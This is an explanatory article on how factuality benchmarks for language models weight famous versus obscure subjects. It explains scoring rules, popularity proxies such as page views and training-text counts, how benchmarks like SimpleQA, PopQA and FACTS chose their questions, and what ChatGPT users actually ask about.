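# Famous subjects in factuality benchmarks and what users actually ask

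## What does a factuality score measure, and how is the fame of a subject measured?

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions or prompts used to measure how often a language model's factual statements are true. Language models are the systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Most of the questions concern an entity, meaning a particular named thing such as a person, town, firm, film or product. Developers and independent testers publish the scores, and people use them to judge how far they can trust a model. Models tend to know more about famous entities than obscure ones, so a benchmark full of famous names can make a model look more reliable than its users will find it, while a benchmark of deliberately obscure questions can make it look less reliable.

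Suppose that a tester puts two sets of 100 questions to the same model. One set asks about national capitals and film stars, and the model gets 95 right. The other asks about small rivers and local firms, and it gets 40 right. Neither figure is the accuracy of the model as such, because each describes the model together with a set of questions. If the tester now pools the sets, the result depends on the mix. Equal parts give 67.5%. Nine questions about famous subjects for every obscure one give 89.5%, and the opposite mix gives 45.5%. In general:

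score = Σ (weight of a group of questions × accuracy in that group)

The sum runs over all the groups, and the weights add up to 1.

Every published average contains such weights, even if nobody set out to choose them. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) asked a range of models 18,171 questions, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered 30.9% correctly. Its accuracy was 41.7% on films, 21.3% on books, 10.0% on academic publishing and 37.1% on an open set drawn from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. Because DBpedia covers more kinds of fact, the open set supplies half of the questions and therefore carries half of the weight. Weighting the four domains equally would have given 27.5%, but neither average is much use to someone who asks only about films.

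### Scoring a single answer

Suppose a user asks, "At which town does the River Yare reach the sea?" and a model replies that the Yare is a river in Norfolk, runs past the southern edge of Norwich, and reaches the sea at Lowestoft. The first two claims are true, but the third is false because the mouth is at Great Yarmouth.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so this reply scores 0. Factual precision is the share of an answer's factual claims that evidence supports, which here is two out of three. Testers use it mostly for long answers. They ask a model for a paragraph about an entity, split the paragraph into single claims and check each one against documents. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) reports factual precision alongside a strict score, which gives an answer 1 if all of its claims are correct and 0 otherwise, so the reply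 about the Yare would get 0.

Papers use "hallucination rate" for different measures. It can be the share of claims that are false (one in three here) or the share of answers or questions with a false statement. Rates per question also differ in what they divide by. Sun and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, so accuracy, hallucination rate and the share of questions the model declines add up to 100%. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide wrong answers only by the questions the model did not get fully right. On their test, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Its wrong answers were therefore 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of all questions.

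The remaining difficulty is abstention, where a model outputs a refusal or "I don't know" instead of an answer. Scoring rules treat abstention in incompatible ways, as the example shows.

| Measure | Reply naming Lowestoft | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Factual precision (Zhao and colleagues) | 2/3 | left out of the average |
| Strict score (Zhao and colleagues) | 0 | 0 |
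| Hallucination rate (Sun and colleagues) | counts as one hallucination | counts as none |
| Omniscience Index (Jackson and colleagues) | −1 | 0 |

The Omniscience Index in the last row is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total number of questions and multiplied by 100. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led the 36 models in 2025 with 4.8, although its accuracy (36%) was below that of GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives an abstention one point out of a possible three.

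These choices can change how models rank. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest factual precision of 15 models, 93.4%, but it gave information on only 73% of the entities. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 scored higher than it did on the strict score, which penalises models for giving no information. Current models still differ widely in how often they decline to answer. On multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Astra declined 63% of the questions that had a valid option, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol declined about 1% of all questions. Wording also matters. ChatGPT's hallucination rate rose by 13 percentage points when Sun and colleagues stopped offering it the option of answering "unsure".

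Factual precision also doesn't account for what an answer leaves out. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) therefore asked models for everything they knew about an entity and also measured recall, the share of facts in a reference collection that the model produced. GPT-5 Nano had a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 8.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash had a precision of 64.0% and a recall of 34.9%. Which model is the more reliable source depends on whether false statements or missing ones harm the user more.

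### With and without web search

In closed-book testing, the model answers from what it learned in training, without web search or documents. Jackson and colleagues test this way to measure what the model itself can recall. Many products search the web before they answer, so for those products a closed-book score describes only part of what the user gets.

Web search does not always make a model more accurate. Zhao and colleagues ran four 2024 models with search on and off. Three of them hallucinated more without it, but Sonar-Large, from the search company Perplexity, hallucinated less. Those systems are old by now, and the size of the effect will have changed, but there is still reason to keep results with and without search apart. With search on, the fame of a subject matters in a second way, since the answer also depends on what the web contains about it and whether the search finds the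 right page.

### Which questions the score should stand for

Two testers may agree on the accuracy in every group and still report different scores because they have different target populations in mind. The target population is the full set of questions a score is meant to cover, and it determines how much weight each group gets.

A factuality score can count every entity once, so that an unvisited stream weighs as much as the Nile. The score then measures how much of the world a model can describe correctly. It can instead count each question once for every time somebody asks it. This gives popular subjects most of the weight and suits anyone who wants to know how often users receive a false answer. A third option is to weight questions by the harm a wrong answer would do. A wrong dose of a medicine would then count for far more than a wrong release date, even if people rarely ask about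 the medicine. Jackson and colleagues move slightly in this direction by choosing fields that together account for 44% of US wages, but wages measure economic importance, not harm. A query log, the record of what people typed into a search engine or chatbot, can supply weights for how often questions are asked, but not for how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Few benchmarks match any of these populations. Sun and colleagues found no existing benchmark that represented either users' interests or the world's knowledge evenly, and they noted that the query logs of the major search engines and models were not public. They instead sampled equal numbers of questions about more popular and less popular entities. This design is good for comparing the groups, but the overall average must be reweighted before it can represent performance on the questions people actually ask.

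### Stand-ins for fame

Researchers cannot directly observe how well known an entity is, so they group entities by fame using proxy measures, each with its own gaps.

The most common proxy for a subject's fame is the number of views of its Wikipedia page. This number reflects what readers want to know, is free, and exists for every page, but it also rises and falls with the news. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) used views from a single month and, to allow for noise, discarded cases where two entities were within 10% of each other. A surge of interest after a model's training ended is not evidence of what the model could have learned, so the page views also have to come from a period that matches the model's training.

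Most importantly, page views leave out entities with no Wikipedia page. In preparing a benchmark on rivers, natural disasters and car models, *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) found 426,449 rivers in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Only 40,914 of them had a page in English, and 17,783 remained after dropping pages that Wikipedia's editors had marked as too short or incomplete. Users do ask about some subjects that page views would miss, since 52% of the entities that Zhao and colleagues extracted from real chatbot conversations had no Wikipedia page among their sources.

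One measure of fame is the number of **incoming links**, meaning links from other Wikipedia pages to the entity's page. Link counts are steadier than page views, but editors create the links, and a page may collect hundreds because it appears in a list or a navigation box. A variant counts how many distinct facts point to the entity in a graph of facts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares this variant with page views and finds a rank correlation of only 0.24, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

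A subject's fame can be measured by its number of Wikidata statements, each of which records a single fact, such as the length of a river. Giordano and Razniewski sort entities into three groups: fewer than 20 statements, 20 to 49, and 50 or more. They include only entities with at least 10 statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. The count reflects how much volunteers and their software have recorded, which may not match public interest. Braslavski and colleagues suspect that the large number of rivers in Wikidata came from bulk imports.

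Models learn from text, so the most direct measure of an entity's fame should be how often its name occurs in a model's training text. Most developers don't publish that text, but the developers of the OLMo models publish all of theirs, 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counts names in that text. Across 2,000 entities, the counts had an average rank correlation of 0.76 with page views. Among the least-mentioned entities, the correlation was 0.10.

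The study's design affected both numbers. The researchers kept the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type from a larger sample, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation. Correlations within a narrow band tend to be low anyway, and among the most-mentioned entities the figure was 0.41. Still, 0.10 means that page views hardly order the obscure entities, and that ordering matters most for a benchmark of rare subjects. Frequency is also an imperfect measure, since a name may occur often without the fact needed to answer the question. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that accuracy follows the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer more closely than page views.

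The last stand-in for fame is **perplexity**, which measures how improbable a name is under a language model. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the name's tokens as it predicts them one by one, so a two-token name with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4. A high value suggests that the name was rare in the model's training data. Zhao and colleagues computed perplexity on the bare name with Meta's Llama-3-8B, which let them rank entities that have no Wikipedia page. But the result depends on the model and on the spelling of the name. An obscure band named after a fruit will have a low perplexity, and a well-known person with an unusual surname may have a high one.

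*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compares a subject's page views with the average log-probability that a model assigns to the subject's name, from which perplexity can be calculated. Across 22 models, the rank correlation averaged 0.70, ranging from 0.51 for the smallest model to 0.85 for the largest.

Robertson and colleagues try to avoid the weaknesses of single measures by combining seven statistics, including page views, links, statements and references, weighted by how well each predicts correct answers. This is sensible for estimating how difficult a question is, but less suitable for showing that fame affects accuracy, because the measure of fame already contains information about accuracy. The combined measure also excludes entities that lack even one of the statistics, so subjects without pages are again missing.

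Braslavski and colleagues computed several measures of fame for all three of their classes and found that agreement between the measures varies by class. For rivers, English page views, page edits and incoming links all correlate above 0.7. For cars the closest pair is edits and views (0.73), and for disasters it is links and views (0.68). Language makes a larger difference. English and Chinese page views correlate at 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for cars but at only 0.16 for disasters, perhaps because people read about the earthquakes and floods that struck near them. An English ranking would therefore be a poor way to choose "famous" disasters for testing a model that Chinese speakers use. Braslavski and colleagues conclude that the measures are not interchangeable, and *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* reaches the same conclusion from different data.

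### Head, torso and tail

Whichever measure they use, many researchers then divide the ranked entities into a head, a torso and a tail, from most to least popular. A common rule gives each tier a third of the total popularity. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with 12 entities that have 24 points in total. One entity has 8 points, one has 4, two have 2 each and eight have 1 each. Each tier gets 8 points, so the head is the top entity alone, the torso is the next three and the tail is the remaining eight.

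Attention is so uneven that the head of a category is very small in practice. Braslavski and colleagues applied the rule to English page views in 2024. A third of all views of river pages went to 81 rivers, including the Yangtze and the Rio Grande. These are 0.2% of the rivers with a page. The head for car models has 267 members, or 3.6%. The River Yare is in the tail, although it has a proper article and many people in Norfolk could describe it.

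The cut shows how much the target population affects the score. A hypothetical model that answers 90% of questions correctly on the 81 head rivers and 30% on all the others would score 30.1% if every river with a page counts once, but 50% if every page view counts once. A plain average over the benchmark's 1,000 rivers, which include the whole head, would be about 35%. The real models that Braslavski and colleagues tested also had lower factual precision on the tail than on the head. Page views are only a stand-in for questions, since people do not ask a chatbot about the same things that they look up in an encyclopedia, or not in the same proportions.

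Studies use different cut-offs for the tail, so a result "on the tail" means little unless the cut-off is given. Sun and colleagues rank film and television titles by their number of votes on IMDb, which puts 767 titles in the head and 99.94% of all titles in the tail. When they rank DBpedia entities by the number of recorded facts, the tail holds 83%. Giordano and Razniewski put 62% of their entities in the lowest group and 5% in the highest. An entity just inside the top 10% would be in their middle group but deep in the tail of the IMDb ranking.

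### Shared names

Obscure entities are also more likely to share a name, which makes some measures of fame unreliable. English Wikipedia had eight Colorado Rivers in September 2025. After removing the bracketed explanations from page titles, Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 names that were not unique among their rivers, 194 among the disasters and 169 among the cars. The perplexity of "Colorado River" is the same for all eight rivers, and a count of the phrase in training text combines them unless someone identifies which river each passage means.

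Shared names also mislead search systems. Chen and colleagues built questions about entities with the same name, such as Abe Lincoln the president and Abe Lincoln the trombonist. When asked which instrument Abe Lincoln plays, one system ranked the president's page first and the musician's sixth. The best system they tested found the right page for 77% of questions about the most popular person with a given name, but 59% of questions about lesser-known namesakes. A wrong answer of this kind may be true of someone else with the same name, which makes the error hard for users to notice.

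Benchmark builders mostly avoid ambiguous names. Zhao and colleagues removed names with more than one meaning, Giordano and Razniewski excluded entities whose names seemed too ambiguous, and Sun and colleagues added identifying details, such as a book's year of publication. Without these precautions, a checker could not determine which answer is right. But a user who lives beside one of the lesser-known Colorado Rivers will probably ask about "the Colorado River" without specifying which one.

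## Which subjects do the main factuality benchmarks ask about?

A benchmark's mix of famous and obscure subjects depends on how its builders collected the questions. Some took questions from search engines or quizzes, some generated them from databases, and some kept only questions that models got wrong. Many builders never measured how well known their subjects are, so the collection method is often the best evidence of whether those subjects are mostly famous or obscure.

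### Search queries and quizzes

Google built *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) from queries that people typed into its search engine. The researchers started with queries of at least eight words that several people had entered within a short period, and used grammatical rules to pick out those that looked like questions. They then ran each one through Google and kept it if a Wikipedia page appeared in the top five results.

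The page did not have to answer the question. Annotators found a passage that answered it for 49% of the questions, and a short answer or a yes or no for 36%. They set aside 14% as bad questions, such as those that were ambiguous or asked for an opinion.

A smaller, open version leaves out the page, so a system has to find or recall the answer. According to *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019), this version keeps only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens, so a Wikipedia page answers every question in it. The full set includes a query about why Queen Elizabeth signed her name "Elizabeth R", but the open version excludes it because the annotators found no short answer.

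These rules favour well-known subjects. A query about a local firm is dropped at the first step if only one person asks it, and a query about a subject that Wikipedia doesn't cover will usually be dropped later. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced the PopQA benchmark, describes Natural Questions and similar sets as "often dominated by subject entities with high popularity". Its researchers used software to find the entities in each question and looked up their Wikipedia page views. If a question had several entities, they counted only the least popular one, so the method if anything understates how famous the subjects are.

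Natural Questions is not a fair sample of what people ask Google. The minimum length removed short queries, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues considered too easy, and the grammatical rules let through few questions beginning with "how to". It is also unclear whether a question asked by thousands of people was more likely to be selected than one asked by a handful. The paper's formal account of the sampling begins with a question drawn "at random from some distribution" but does not specify the distribution.

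For TriviaQA, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They searched the web and Wikipedia for supporting pages and kept the 95,956 questions, out of 110,495, whose answer appeared in at least one of those pages. In a sample of 200, 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. This is limited evidence of fame, because Wikipedia had more than 11 million titles, including everyday words such as "soup" and "barber". The repetition of answers is stronger evidence, since the whole set has only 40,478 different answers, or one for every 2.4 questions.

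Quiz setters often pair an obscure clue with a famous answer so that contestants have some chance of getting it right. One TriviaQA question describes the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War and asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film it inspired. A model that knows nothing about the campaign can still answer *The Guns of Navarone* from the film's year and genre. A user who asks a chatbot about the campaign itself gives no such clue, so accuracy on quiz questions probably overstates how much a model knows about the less familiar subjects in them.

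### Biographies and other long answers

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asks models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, many of whom are not celebrities. It sorts candidates into five bands of popularity and four regions of the world, then samples evenly from the 20 resulting groups. It measures popularity by page views or mentions in Wikipedia, whichever number is higher. The lowest band covers values below 100 and the next covers values below 1,000. About two fifths of the people should therefore come from these two bands, which would make up very little of the sample if people were weighted by page views.

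However, the published average may tilt back towards famous people, because it leaves out everyone the model declined to write about. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama and Claude models refused more often when the subject was obscure. If ChatGPT did the same, the people left in its average are better known than the 183 as a whole.

*HalluLens* contains one task that covers well-known and obscure subjects evenly and another that leaves out obscure ones. For both, Bang and colleagues started with 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia articles and divided them into ten bands by harmonic centrality, which is high for a page that can be reached from many other pages in a few clicks. They use it to estimate how often a page's content occurs in training data. For PreciseWikiQA, a short-answer test, they took 500 articles from each band and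 had a model write a question about a random section of each. For LongWiki, a long-answer test, they took 50 articles from each of the five easier bands "to avoid long-tail knowledge", because if models refuse most of the prompts, little text remains to check for errors.

LongWiki is an unusually clear example of a benchmark designed to favour well-known subjects. Even the hardest band of PreciseWikiQA leaves out the most obscure subjects, since every subject in it has a good Wikipedia article.

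Questions about well-known subjects can still be hard. For example, PreciseWikiQA includes a question about who played the flute on George Harrison's "Living in the Material World". Many people have heard of Harrison, but few could name the flautist. If questions are classified only by the popularity of their subject, this one will count as easy.

LongFact, from 2024, contains about 2,200 prompts that a language model wrote to elicit long answers. Braslavski and colleagues compare the popularity measures of ten datasets and record none for LongFact, so we can only infer whether it favours famous subjects. It probably does, because a model can write prompts only about subjects whose names it produces, and Abdallah and colleagues found that models tend to assign higher probabilities to the names of popular subjects. Measuring how strongly LongFact favours them would require counting page views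 or links.

### Questions generated from databases

Researchers who want obscure subjects usually take them from a database. PopQA uses Wikidata, where a statement has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "*The Cocoanuts*, producer, Walter Wanger". PopQA has a question template for each of 16 relations, such as "Who was the producer of [subject]?", and a program inserted the subjects to produce about 14,000 questions. Any object that Wikidata lists for that subject and relation counts as a correct answer.

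Few people would ask many of these questions. Wikidata holds many facts that few people are curious about, and a template applies to every subject that has the relation. For example, "What genre is Unknown?" refers to a pulp magazine, and "In what country is Pierre?" refers to the capital of South Dakota. Someone who wanted to know would specify that they meant the magazine or the city.

These oddities can raise or lower a score. Missing context and gaps in the database make questions harder. PopQA accepts only Robert Rodriguez as the producer of *The Faculty*, so "Elizabeth Avellan" counted as wrong, although Avellan did produce the film. Other questions are easier because a name in them hints at the answer. A model can often guess a nationality from a surname, and in EntityQuestions, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, the answer to a question about the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce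 is Marseille.

PopQA's researchers did not sample Wikidata evenly, because obscure subjects would then have crowded out the famous ones they needed for comparison. They counted how often a subject's names occurred in an 800-megabyte sample of web text, called that frequency *f*, drew a random number *R* between 0 and 1, and kept the statement if

*f* > e^(8*R* − 6)

The chance of passing this test is (ln *f* + 6) / 8, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. If *f* is a plain count, a subject with no mentions cannot pass, a subject with one mention has a 75% chance, and a subject with eight or more is certain to pass. The researchers also stopped adding statements for a relation once they had 2,000. PopQA's subjects are therefore much more obscure than those in Natural Questions, but still more famous than those in Wikidata as a whole.

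EntityQuestions, from 2021, has about 24,000 questions built from Wikidata statements. Its builders measured a subject's popularity by the number of Wikipedia links to it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* describes sampling based on those counts, while Braslavski and colleagues say the counts were used in a later analysis. Both papers treat the set as a source of long-tail subjects. EntityQuestions doesn't record which entity each question refers to, so the PopQA researchers could use only the 82% of questions whose subject matched a single Wikidata entry.

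Sun and colleagues built Head-to-Tail in a similar way, but from DBpedia, the film site IMDb, the book site Goodreads and two indexes of academic work. They used 423 templates. ChatGPT drafted the 393 for DBpedia, and the researchers corrected them. Each template supplied equal numbers of questions about head, torso and tail entities. Some questions sound natural, such as one about who wrote a particular book, but another asks for the profession of a person "known for John Carter (2012)".

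Compared with a sample that gives every IMDb title the same chance, Head-to-Tail strongly favours popular titles. The 767 titles in its head tier supply a third of the questions about titles, although almost all titles are in the tail. Compared with a sample weighted by votes, it leans towards less popular titles, though much less than its name suggests. Each of the three tiers holds a third of all votes and supplies a third of the questions, so the tiers have the same weights as they would in a vote-weighted sample. But every title within a tier is equally likely to be selected, so the 767th most popular title is as likely to appear as the first.

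### Questions chosen for difficulty

As models improved, the best ones scored too close to the maximum on Natural Questions and TriviaQA for those benchmarks to tell them apart. OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 as a harder replacement, with 4,326 short-answer questions written by human raters. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes most of these questions as niche and gives examples, including one about how many games Matija Radović played for a university basketball team in the 2017–18 season.

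The audit by Haas and colleagues also found that SimpleQA drew on a narrow range of source documents. It has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, eight about the codes of regional transport offices in India, and seven about episodes of *South Park*. Haas and colleagues suspect that the raters' incentives caused this, since a rater who has found a useful page can write many similar questions from it. Almost a third of all answers are dates, and another quarter are names of people.

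To make SimpleQA Verified, the Google researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions in several steps:

1. They allowed only one question per source document, which left 3,095.
2. They removed questions with very similar meanings or wording, which left 2,664.
3. They removed questions whose sources belonged to publishers that restrict the use of their pages by AI companies, which left 1,855.
4. They balanced topics and types of answer, which left 1,218.
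5. They removed questions on which sources disagreed, and corrected others, which left 1,073.
6. They discarded 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly.

Haas and colleagues also considered difficulty in the earlier steps. When choosing between questions from the same source, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. The resulting benchmark covers more varied subjects than SimpleQA, but there is no reason to think that its subjects are better known.

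FACTS Parametric, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), began with questions much closer to what users ask. The researchers collected questions that reflected the interest of many users, and examples such as "kevin abstract hometown" and "cristian mijares record" look like real search queries. Because this method tended to produce popular, easy topics, they chose the least frequent topics among those that qualified. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered each question using web search, and the researchers kept only questions whose answers were supported by a Wikipedia page. They next applied adversarial filtering, which keeps only questions that chosen models answer wrongly. Five open-weight models, whose internal numbers are published, tried each question without search, and the researchers dropped it if any of the five matched Gemini's answer. Three human annotators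 checked each question that was left, and the final set has 2,104 questions.

Cheng and colleagues present the topics of these questions as showing what hard factual queries look like in real traffic. At most, the topics show which kinds of subject those queries cover. The share of questions on each subject cannot match real traffic, because the researchers picked the rarest topics and discarded every question that any of five models could answer.

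The same leaderboard includes FACTS Search, a set of 1,884 questions for models with web search. To build the largest part of the set, the researchers extracted questions about little-known entities from Wikipedia and replaced each name with a description. A question about John Lennon's birthplace, for instance, could become one about the birthplace of "Yoko Ono's spouse". Another question requires adding the birth years of three Olympic boxers. These questions reasonably test whether a model can combine several searches, but they are even less like what people ask than PopQA's templates.

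AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson and colleagues had an AI agent write 6,000 questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and used the results of models from several laboratories to keep the set difficult. The agent revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on a single document.

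Many of these questions have no entity whose fame would matter. One is about the heating value of coal coke in British thermal units per ton, and another is about how many arteries cross the rim of the pelvis in adult men. Such questions may be as hard as those about Colombian municipalities, but the difficulty comes from specialised facts about familiar subjects, so page views would not show it.

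Popularity figures for the subjects in these benchmarks are hard to find. The papers by Haas et al., Cheng et al. and Jackson et al. sort questions by topic but do not report page views or link counts, and the comparison by Braslavski et al. does not include SimpleQA or any of its successors. The evidence that the benchmarks favour obscure subjects comes from their selection rules, their builders' descriptions and sample questions. This evidence is strong for SimpleQA but weak for AA-Omniscience, whose questions are more safely described as difficult than as obscure.

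### Four filters and their effects

Four kinds of selection recur across these benchmarks, and they do not all move scores in the same direction. *SimpleQA Verified* is unusual in showing the size of some of these effects, because Haas and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro after every step in building the benchmark. They report the model's F1 score, which combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted.

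FActScore, both *HalluLens* tasks and FACTS Parametric require subjects to have a Wikipedia page, and Natural Questions has a looser version of this requirement. This raises scores relative to the accuracy users experience, because it excludes the subjects people have written least about, and models know less about those. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao and colleagues), which checked answers against web pages instead, found that models hallucinated more about entities without a Wikipedia page. Other benchmarks accept other sources, but they all need some published record.

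Requiring one short, undisputed answer also tends to raise scores. Gemini's F1 rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when Haas and colleagues removed or corrected questions with conflicting sources, and to 58.4 when they began to accept a range of values for numerical answers. Part of this increase came from no longer marking some correct answers as errors. But disputed subjects are also harder for models, and users still ask about them. Other features of the benchmarks can lower scores. Short answers are often exact dates and numbers, for which partial knowledge is rarely enough, and Cheng and colleagues excluded yes-or-no questions because models can guess the answers.

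Question writers' interests can steer a benchmark towards well-known subjects or obscure ones. Quiz setters pushed TriviaQA towards answers that an audience would recognise, whereas SimpleQA's raters produced a cluster of questions asking for dates connected with small towns in Colombia. That cluster makes up 2.8% of SimpleQA, so a model that had learned all those dates could score almost three percentage points higher than one that had learned none. The overall effect of such repetition on Gemini's score seems to have been small. When researchers removed 1,662 of the 4,326 questions to reduce shared sources and similar questions, Gemini's F1 fell only from 55.1 to 54.4, even though they favoured difficult questions when choosing which to keep.

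Removing easy questions lowers scores, often by a lot. When Haas and colleagues discarded the last 73 easy questions, Gemini's F1 fell from 58.4 to 55.6. FACTS Parametric filtered much more strictly, excluding every question that at least one of five models answered correctly. Those five models would score close to zero on the finished benchmark, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%.

Adversarial filtering also changes the mix of subjects, even if the builders ignore fame. Suppose 800 of 1,000 candidate questions are about famous subjects and 200 are about obscure ones. The filter model correctly answers 90% of the famous group and 40% of the obscure group. If the builders keep only the questions it gets wrong, 80 questions about famous subjects and 120 about obscure ones remain. The share about obscure subjects has risen from 20% to 60%, and the remaining questions about famous subjects are unusually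 difficult.

The choice of filtering models can also affect the ranking. GPT-4o, one of the three models that Haas and colleagues used for filtering, had an F1 score 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, close relatives of another filtering model, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. Shared mistakes among related models could explain this pattern, although the other changes to the benchmark may have contributed. Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by filtering with open-weight models and ranking proprietary ones.

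The table lists the benchmarks' selection rules. In the last column, "famous" and "obscure" mean that a benchmark's subjects are probably more famous or more obscure than those people ask about, as far as one can judge from how the benchmark was built.

| Benchmark | Year | Source of questions | Popularity control | Main filters | Likely lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 14 quiz websites | None | Answer appears in a retrieved page | Famous |
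| Natural Questions | 2019 | Google queries of eight words or more | None | Several users; Wikipedia page in top five results; short answer in open version | Famous |
| EntityQuestions | 2021 | Wikidata templates | Wikipedia links | Answer recorded in Wikidata | Obscure |
| PopQA | 2022 | Wikidata templates | Higher chance for names common on the web | Answer recorded in Wikidata | Obscure |
| FActScore | 2023 | People in Wikidata | Even sampling from five bands | Wikipedia page | Obscure, before abstentions |
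| Head-to-Tail | 2023 | Templates over five databases | Equal thirds from head, torso and tail | Stable facts in text form | Somewhat obscure |
| LongFact | 2024 | Prompts by a language model | None | Long answer | Probably famous |
| SimpleQA | 2024 | Human raters | None | Short answer; difficulty | Obscure |
| PreciseWikiQA | 2025 | Model's questions on good Wikipedia articles | Even sampling from ten bands | Answer of ten words or fewer | Mixed, all well documented |
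| LongWiki | 2025 | Model's questions on good Wikipedia articles | Five most central bands only | Answer of four sentences or more | Famous |
| SimpleQA Verified | 2025 | SimpleQA | None | No near-duplicates, disputed answers or easy questions | Obscure |
| FACTS Parametric | 2025 | Questions of interest to many users | Least frequent eligible topics | Wikipedia support; short answer; five models failed | Obscure and difficult |
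| FACTS Search | 2025 | Human raters, Wikipedia and Google's database of facts | Tail entities in largest part | Unique, lasting answer; one model failed without search | Obscure and difficult |
| AA-Omniscience | 2025 | AI agent using authoritative sources | None | Short answer; expert difficulty | Difficult, fame unknown |

### How far the charge of favouring fame holds in 2026

Some factuality benchmarks, mainly the older ones, overweight famous subjects. Natural Questions and TriviaQA do, LongWiki does by design, and LongFact probably does. But Natural Questions and TriviaQA no longer distinguish the leading models, so they have little influence on which model looks most reliable today.

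Few of the benchmarks that still make that distinction share the fault. SimpleQA became a standard test for new models, and the FACTS suite and AA-Omniscience have leaderboards whose operators add new models as they appear. Their builders looked for hard questions, which led them to obscure subjects in SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric. A low score on one of these tests is therefore poor evidence that a model often misleads people who ask about ordinary things.

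If every entity in the world should count equally, even PopQA and Head-to-Tail contain too many famous subjects, and every benchmark in the table neglects subjects that nobody has documented. A municipality in Colombia may be obscure to most English speakers, but it has a recorded founding date and a web page that a rater could cite. A café that opened last month may have neither, although its neighbours may well ask a chatbot what time it closes.

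## What do people ask chatbots and search engines about?

Facts such as a café's closing time matter to a factuality score only if people ask about them. Most of the records that could show how often people do so belong to the companies that run chatbots. These companies have published a good deal about the kinds of help people want, such as writing, advice or looking something up, but much less about which people, places and firms they ask about.

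### Information-seeking on ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) published the best-known figures in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. Nobody on the research team read the messages. A tool removed personal details, then a language model put each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers grouped the categories into seven topics.

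The topic Seeking Information grew from 14% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Total messages grew more than fivefold in the same year, so information-seeking messages grew more than eightfold, to roughly 600 million a day. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages, and Practical Guidance, which covers tutoring, how-to advice and health, stayed at about 29%.

Seeking Information consists of specific information, products people might buy, and recipes. Specific information is the largest of all 24 categories. De Vynck, in *ChatGPT's most searched*, reports that product questions were 2.1% of information-seeking messages, but the chart in the paper shows that figure as a share of all messages. Seeking Information averaged about 21% of all messages over the whole period, so specific information and recipes together made up about 19%.

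OpenAI has since begun publishing these figures regularly as Signals. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the most common uses this summer. Outside work, people asked for information or advice more often than they asked ChatGPT to produce something. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026. These data exclude company accounts and the coding product Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use.

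OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. A subject's fame varies by language, as the weak agreement between English and Chinese page views for natural disasters showed. A benchmark that picks its famous subjects from English Wikipedia may therefore miss the subjects that are famous to most of these users.

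### Why the categories don't measure fame

OpenAI's published instructions for the classifier define specific information as including "well-known individuals, current events, historical events, and other facts and knowledge". This wording isn't evidence that people mostly ask about the well known, because there is no separate category for obscure people. A question about Marie Curie, which is one of OpenAI's examples, and a question about a dentist in Norwich would probably both count as specific information.

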